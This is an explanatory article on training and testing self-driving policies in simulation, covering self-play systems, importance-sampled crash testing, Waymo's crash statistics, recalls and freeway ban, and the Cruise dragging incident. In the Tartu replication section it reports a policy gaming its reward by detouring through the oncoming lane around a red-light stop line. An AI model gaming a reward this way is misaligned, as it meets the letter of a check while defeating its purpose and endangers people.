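Cusumano-Towner's group at Apple trained a driving policy through self-play, in which the policy also controls the other road users, and used no recordings of human driving. Their simulator, GigaFlow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on distorted versions of eight maps. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 in total.

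A car earns 1 point for reaching a goal or a waypoint on its route. A collision changes its reward by

−(α + 0.1v),

where v is its speed in metres per second and α is a number between 0 and 3, drawn at random for each car. At 20 metres per second, a collision costs the most careful cars 5 points and the least careful 2. Leaving the road costs up to 3 points and running a red light up to 1. Smaller terms reward smooth driving and staying in lane.

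Each car observed its own α but not those of other cars, so it had to cope with neighbours that might put little weight on avoiding collisions. Up to 5% of cars occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. These cars' experience was left out of the training data, so the policy learned to deal with bad drivers without learning to drive like them.

As the policy improves, most of its driving becomes uneventful. The training program therefore discards about 80% of the data and keeps the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected. In a shorter training run without this filter, the policy ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

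GigaFlow detects when two vehicles' outlines cross but does not simulate the impact. It limits braking to 5 metres per second squared and sideways acceleration to 4, which most dry roads allow. Ice may allow only about 1, so the policy never trains on skids. *SHRED* (2026) also notes that all of GigaFlow's road users move by the same vehicle equations, so a simulated pedestrian cannot step sideways off a kerb.

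### Seventeen years without an incident

In a long simulator test, the policy averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. That is more than three times the average distance Americans drive between police-reported crashes.

The test was much calmer than training. The researchers set all 50 cars in each world to drive cautiously, removed the random errors in their movements, and let them make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. They also made vehicles appear larger to the cars than they were, which encouraged wider gaps. The low collision rate therefore applies to traffic made up of cautious copies of the same driving policy.

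The policy also did well among unfamiliar traffic. It scored 94.7 on the CARLA benchmark, 93.8 on nuPlan and 99.2 on Waymax, compared with previous bests of 88.3, 92.2 and 94.3. Waymax starts from recordings made by Waymo's cars, but the other vehicles in this test followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that other cars had made 104 unavoidable, that 78 scenes had started with vehicles or pedestrians already in contact, and that the policy could have avoided the other five. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so the policy had about one avoidable collision per 20 hours. This is not an estimate for ordinary driving, because the scenes include many difficult turns and merges, and sensor errors or erratic traffic contributed to the five collisions. But the rate is thousands of times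 higher than one incident in 17.5 years, which suggests that the 17.5-year figure depends heavily on how the other cars drive.

### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GigaFlow's approach with the aim of running a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained their policies on a map with 436 km of the city's lanes. The better of their two policies collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for GigaFlow's. Their policy had a tenth as many parameters as GigaFlow's and was trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving instead of 9,500.

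At first, the simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because nothing limited their grip. The researchers added friction, with a coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, and random errors of up to 10% in steering and acceleration. Without these errors, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way. The friction range covers only roads with good grip and excludes icy ones, where the coefficient is roughly 0.1.

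The policy also sometimes avoided the penalty for crossing a stop line on red by driving around the line through the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others happened because CARLA counts a violation differently.

They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. When both cars run the same policy, any shared habit that prevents a collision works equally well. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, so the same habit could cause a crash. *SPACeR* (2025) objects to self-play more generally because reward-maximizing policies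 may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

Careful driving offered limited protection from careless drivers. In training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although such cars would appear in fewer than a fifth of random pairs. The other car's weight made little difference.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies collide too often for real roads. The policies also had perfect detection of every nearby object during training, whereas a real car must handle sensor errors and people hidden behind walls or vehicles.

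### Self-play on real cars

GigaFlow's policy drove only in simulation, but Xiaomi has since used self-play to train a policy for real-world deployment. Xiaomi's training system, DriveRL, starts from 922,703 recorded scenes. Background cars in the standard version follow a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but in the version for deployment the policy also controls some of them, because replayed and rule-based cars do not respond as real drivers do.

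DriveRL's reward at each step is

h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂…q₆ / 110),

where h is the penalty for a serious event such as a collision, d is 1 if that event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six q's score safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules from 0 to 1. Multiplying them means that a car cannot make up for a zero on safety by driving smoothly.

Self-play barely changed the nuPlan scores. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark's IDM traffic, in which a policy earns no credit for handling more natural interactions. The scores also cannot show how often the policy would crash on real roads.

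DriveRL is given the exact positions of other road users, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. *DriveZero* therefore trains a second network to produce DriveRL's paths from camera images. On a benchmark of recorded scenes, the no-collision score was 99.8 out of 100 for DriveRL, 99.0 for the camera network and 100 for human drivers. Extra training in simulated scenes raised the camera network's score to 99.2. With that training, the camera network was still worse than human drivers at avoiding collisions, but its overall score was higher, 95.3 against 94.8, because it made more progress along its route.

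Other projects are at earlier stages or have published less. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the company's use of self-play to train autonomous trucks for rare dangerous encounters. *TerraZero* (2026) leaves tests on physical vehicles to future work. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) ran a CARLA-trained policy on a full-size car without further training, but describes such deployments as very limited. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) got a real car to closely follow a simulated car's path, but left higher speeds to future work. Following a path accurately is necessary for avoiding a crash, but it does not test whether the policy chooses a safe path.

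### Imitating people and penalizing collisions

Lu's group at Waymo and Google combined imitation with RL. Their method maximizes

expected reward + λ · E[log π(a | s)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the human driver's action a in situation s, E is the average over the recordings, and λ sets the weight given to imitation. Where recordings are plentiful, imitation guides the policy. In unusual situations, it relies more on the reward.

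The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it falls steadily as the car gets closer. This worked better than a penalty applied only at failure, probably because the policy could also learn from near misses.

To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if a planning program drove them again. They used the hardest 10% of scenes for policy training. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road, and how far it drove compared with the human driver.

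| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of single actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation of whole simulated drives | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it did 0.36 percentage points worse, about as much as results varied between training runs. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

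The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the policy's car, which makes the failures harder to interpret. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 happened because it had left the recorded path and a replayed road user ran into it, compared with 6 out of 40 for the better imitation method. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases, but a car that slows unexpectedly at a junction can get hit from behind in reality too. Lu and colleagues suggest using traffic that reacts.

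*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a little human driving data to self-play. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of human data reduced the rate of at-fault collisions among IDM traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Three hours of data helped less, reducing it to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced the rate to 3.2%, so a wider range of training situations helped much more than these small amounts of human data.

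### Making rare crashes common

Testers can also make dangerous events more frequent and then correct for the higher frequency. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters, so a simulator with natural traffic would need about 100,000 runs to produce one crash.

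Now suppose the simulator makes the other car cut in half the time. In 1,000 runs, there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the natural probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated one:

(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002.

The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. Reaching the same precision with natural traffic would take about five million runs. Dejavu uses the same kind of weight to score a new policy on an old policy's runs.

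Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to road traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves and weighted the results to correct for how often the cars made them.

The correction is unbiased only if the tester knows the natural frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen three times in 10,000 encounters, the estimate above is a third of the correct value. The simulator must also produce every important kind of crash at least occasionally, because reweighting cannot account for crashes that never occur in simulation.

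During training, designers may choose not to correct for the higher frequency of crashes in simulation. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 would reflect how often crashes happen on the road, but a rare collision would again barely affect the policy's average reward. Without the weights, a policy that meets a dangerous driver in every second encounter may become too timid. Lu's group did not reweight their difficult scenes. Training on the hardest 10% of scenes, rather than all of them, reduced the combined policy's overall failure rate from 3.35% to 2.81%, but also reduced the distance it covered from 95% of the human driver's to 88%. The distance varied a lot between training runs, so this is only weak evidence of timidity.

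### Generated floods and elephants

All of these simulators represent traffic as moving boxes, so they cannot test whether a car recognizes a hazard. A world model can generate the sensor readings as well. But if it learns only from a company's own recordings, it has the same shortage of crash examples as a policy trained to imitate those recordings.

Waymo (2026) says its World Model can generate events that its cars have never recorded because it builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant. The company adapted Genie 3 to produce camera images and readings from lidar, a type of laser scanner. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and can turn ordinary dashcam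 footage into a simulation.

The company also says that the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, as it would in an evasive swerve. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene fail in this case because the original sensors never captured the view from the car's new position.

These are demonstrations, and Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of their accuracy. A generated video can look realistic but show unrealistic physics. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. A video of the car stopping on ice after 40 metres might look convincing, but a policy trained on it would learn to brake far too late. Engineers could check for such errors by comparing generated stopping distances and skids with measurements from a test track.

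Simulations need less accurate physics for some hazards than for others. To avoid a flooded street, a car has to recognize the water and stop before reaching it, so a simulation that looks right may be enough, even if it doesn't model how the car would float. Recovering from a skid needs more accurate physics because it depends on tyre grip throughout the manoeuvre. Learned simulators can also be overconfident about long sequences, as *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found for a robot.

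In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard system checks every path the driving policy proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, much like the safety filter on the indoor drone. Because this system can also prevent crashes, the company's safety record on real roads doesn't measure how much the policy learned from simulated hazards.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct way to check a driving simulator is to stage the same event in simulation and in the real world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to find cases where an autonomous car behaved safely or unsafely, then repeated some of them with a real car on a test track.

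| Result in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 14 | 1 near miss |

The simulated result matched the track result in 19 of the 23 runs, or 83%. If the runs were independent, a simulator that could not predict danger would separate the cases this well only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that simulation can help testers choose which cases to try on a track. The comparison does not test whether a policy trained in the simulator would learn to avoid the same dangers.

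Testing a case that is dangerous only in simulation wastes some track time, but missing one that is dangerous only in reality could put an unsafe car on the road. One near miss in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 32%. Fremont and colleagues found that near miss only because they also tested cases that the simulator had rated safe. Developers who track-test only their simulated failures would never find this kind of error.

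## Waymo's crash record and recalls

Track tests can show whether a car avoids one staged danger, but not how often it crashes in ordinary traffic. The largest public record on that question comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which relies heavily on simulation to develop its driving software. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

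Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued at least five recalls. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Driving through a closed lane counts as a crash only if the car hits something, so crash statistics can omit such failures.

### How Waymo built the comparison

Waymo calculated the human crash rate from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways.

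The human crash rate counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is effectively per vehicle too, because usually only one car in a crash belongs to Waymo. Police-reported crashes in the US involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look little more than half as likely to crash as they are.

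Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32% that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The table shows the results in crashes per million miles.

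| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the driver's own vehicle | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers' rates differ. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An error in a city's human rate could therefore change its result substantially.

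The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also measures new, well-equipped cars against all vehicles on the road, but the cars' age probably explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from 2018 to 2021.

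### Why serious crashes fell furthest

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of their total of about 183 injury crashes.

Many of these crashes were probably other drivers rear-ending a Waymo car. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but the airbag figures fit this explanation, because front airbags open mainly in the striking car. In crashes where an airbag opens in any vehicle, one opens in the human driver's own car about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-sixth of the time for Waymo cars. Being hit from behind at low speed can easily cause a minor injury but seldom a serious one, so these crashes keep the injury rate up without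 adding much to the serious-injury rate.

The figure for serious injuries is also less precise than the one for all injury crashes. It is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The equivalent range for all injury crashes is 79% to 85%. Small changes in the headline number therefore mean little, such as the change from 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*) to 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

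### Outside checks

Waymo made these calculations itself, but other researchers can repeat them. The company has to report even minor collisions to NHTSA, offers the data for download, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). This does not contradict the 82%, because it covers earlier years and a different class of crash. In Austin, however, the institute found that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles. The Austin fleet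 may have improved, or its early crashes may have been mostly minor.

Hawkins also reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a meaningful comparison, so the 82% figure excludes freeways, where its cars later failed most visibly.

### How many deaths to expect

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. A rough calculation shows how far off it is. About 100 people die on American roads each day, a figure given in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That gives

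100 × 365 / 3.2 trillion ≈ 1.14 deaths per 100 million miles,

or about 3.1 deaths over 271.3 million miles.

Human drivers would average 3.1 deaths over this distance and would have none about 4.5% of the time. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be only borderline evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Some of Waymo's roughly three crashes in the category of serious injury or death may have been fatal, but the category doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. If none were fatal, Waymo's true death rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.2 times the human rate. If all three were, with one death each, it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 times the human rate. In that case, Waymo's cars would have to reach about 680 million miles without a fourth death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower.

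The expected number is uncertain because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The national rate also counts each death once, although the crash may have involved two or more vehicles. If fatal crashes involve 1.8 vehicles each, as other crashes do on average, human drivers would be in about 5.5 fatal crashes over the same distance. Three or fewer would still happen by chance about one time in five.

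Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with their software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they can't show whether the simulator is accurate.

These calculations all treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for human drivers because they make their mistakes separately. But thousands of cars running the same software can fail in the same way on the same day, and Waymo's freeway failures clustered in this way.

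### School buses

When a carmaker recalls vehicles in the United States, it files a report with NHTSA, which publishes it. For driverless taxis, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the cars may go. Waymo's reports on school buses, floods and the first freeway recall describe what the cars did and often why, but they do not mention simulation, so readers can only infer whether the simulator included each hazard.

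NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the clearest explanation. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

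The car detected the bus and at first responded correctly, so its perception had not failed. The software had ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. Each part of the software may have worked well when tested alone, since the feature caused no known problems until the predictions changed. A simulated test could have caught the fault only if it ran the feature and the changed predictions together, with a stopped school bus, long enough for the car to start moving again.

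Waymo found the problem on real roads, where its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November. There were no collisions. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November.

It is doubtful whether the update solved the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 6 November 2026, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. But the period after the update was almost a year and the period before it about two months, so most incidents could fall after the update even if the rate had dropped sharply. The later cases may also have other causes.

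### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow for such water but not stop.

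Again the car had detected the hazard, so the fault lay in its response, which the report does not explain. Because the defect affected only faster roads, the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic. Alternatively, it may have misjudged the depth.

Waymo could simulate floods at the time. When it presented its World Model two months earlier, the examples included a flooded street. But the company has not said whether it trained its driving policy on such scenes, or whether any of them were on fast roads. If a simulated car could drive slowly through deep water undamaged, training would reward the behaviour described in the recall, much as training in Habitat rewarded robots for sliding along walls.

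As an immediate remedy, Waymo changed its maps and kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. When it filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix. The restriction can prevent accidents without teaching the cars anything, so fewer accidents would not show that the cars had learned to stop.

### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed freeway ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered a construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars.

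NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the two sets of events to different causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. The Bay Area explanation leaves open whether the cars misread the cones, or read them correctly and drove through to avoid another hazard. An engineer would need to know which, because better recognition would not fix the second problem.

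Waymo's update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

After the fix, cars still entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to documents for the next recall (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo released another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo says that none of the eleven events caused a collision or an injury.

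The earlier series had 13 events in 38 days and the later one had 11 in 40 days. These daily rates are similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring and may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update made the cars safer.

### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on U.S. Route 101. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates these entries to 5 November,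 which would place them among the first eight events in the recall.

Another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The published accounts do not explain whether the software classified the police cars as slow traffic or detected the roadblock and tried to pass it anyway. A simulator with ordinary traffic could easily omit such a roadblock, since it requires several vehicles to coordinate in an unusual way.

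The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars. It included the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system as well as the fifth, which was the only one covered by the June recall. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines perception with the choice of action. At the end of November, the only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways.

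Waymo's simulator is unlikely to have lacked construction zones by then, because they are common and by June the company had 13 real failures that it could recreate. More likely, the simulated closures differed from real ones in some way that mattered, or the software still ranked other dangers higher in some situations. The update of 6 November is weaker evidence about simulation than it first appears, because reducing exposure may have meant routing the cars away from closures. If so, the later failures came from incomplete information about where workers had closed lanes.

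### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, also for its whole driverless fleet, because its cars had failed to stay stopped at intersections where police were directing traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had updated the software before filing. It is too early to know whether this fix will last.

Waymo knew about the hazard and, in August 2026, gave an officer's hand signals at a collision scene as an example of why its software uses vision-language models, which interpret images with the help of knowledge from text. The phrase "stay stopped" suggests that at least some cars had stopped correctly and then moved too soon, as they had with school buses. In both situations, the car would have passed a simulated test that ended once it stopped.

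### Cruise and the seconds after a collision

A 2023 crash involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, exposed a danger that Waymo's recalls do not cover. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

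In its recall report, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of staying still. The first collision would have been difficult to avoid, but the dragging resulted from a separate maneuver after the car had stopped. Many simulated drones and robots in earlier experiments could not have learned what to do after a collision, because their training runs ended on impact. Cruise's explanation does not show whether its simulator had the same limitation. Any developer can test for it by continuing simulated runs after a collision and placing a person where the car cannot easily detect them.

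### How much of the record comes from simulation

Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence that its cars are safer than the average human driver on city streets. It is much weaker evidence that this safety comes from what the cars learned in simulation, because several other things also prevent crashes.

Some of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers requires no special skill at avoiding danger. Alcohol, phones and fatigue don't impair its software, which is designed to keep to the speed limit. A car that drove only as well as a sober, attentive person would crash less often than the average driver. Waymo has compared its software with such a person in specific traffic conflicts, but it cannot compare their crash rates because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

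The equipment also helps. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, cameras detect signs and traffic lights, and radar measures the speed of objects, even in rain and fog. Detailed maps provide information about a junction before the car reaches it. When the software encounters something unusual, it can request more information from a remote worker. Waymo also limits where and when its cars drive, as it did after the flood.

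Waymo's validation layer, an onboard system that checks proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws, could also hide mistakes by the driving policy. The crash rate reflects only the dangerous paths that the layer fails to block, and Waymo's safety statistics do not include the number it blocks.

The recalls show that this backstop layer also has limits. Driving into a closed lane is illegal, so the layer should in principle have prevented it, and Waymo has not explained why it did not. If the layer relies on the same interpretation of the scene as the policy, it cannot stop the car from entering a closed lane when the policy has failed to recognize the closure. The layer also uses reinforcement learning, some of which may have taken place in simulation, so switching it off might not fully isolate the effect of simulated training.

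Waymo also uses real driving to improve its software. A program called the Critic searches for poor driving in the millions of miles that the cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers can then correct the software and test the change in simulation. For example, they might simulate a thousand variations of a near miss in Phoenix and then update the whole fleet. Dividing the credit for such an update between road driving and simulation would make little sense.

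The most direct experiment would compare the crash rate of the normal software with that of a version trained without simulation. No responsible company would put that version on public roads without a safety driver, and the two crash rates would no longer be comparable if it used one.

A more practical test would use the software releases that Waymo already puts on the road. If the company published the crash rate its simulator predicted for each release, outsiders could check whether releases that did better in simulation also did better on the road. Waymo's public comparison combines the miles from all its releases, partly because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. Splitting the roughly 183 injury crashes into ten equal groups would leave about 18 in each, enough to reveal a release twice as dangerous as the rest but not one 20% worse. The test would be impossible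 for serious-injury crashes, because the whole record contains only about three.
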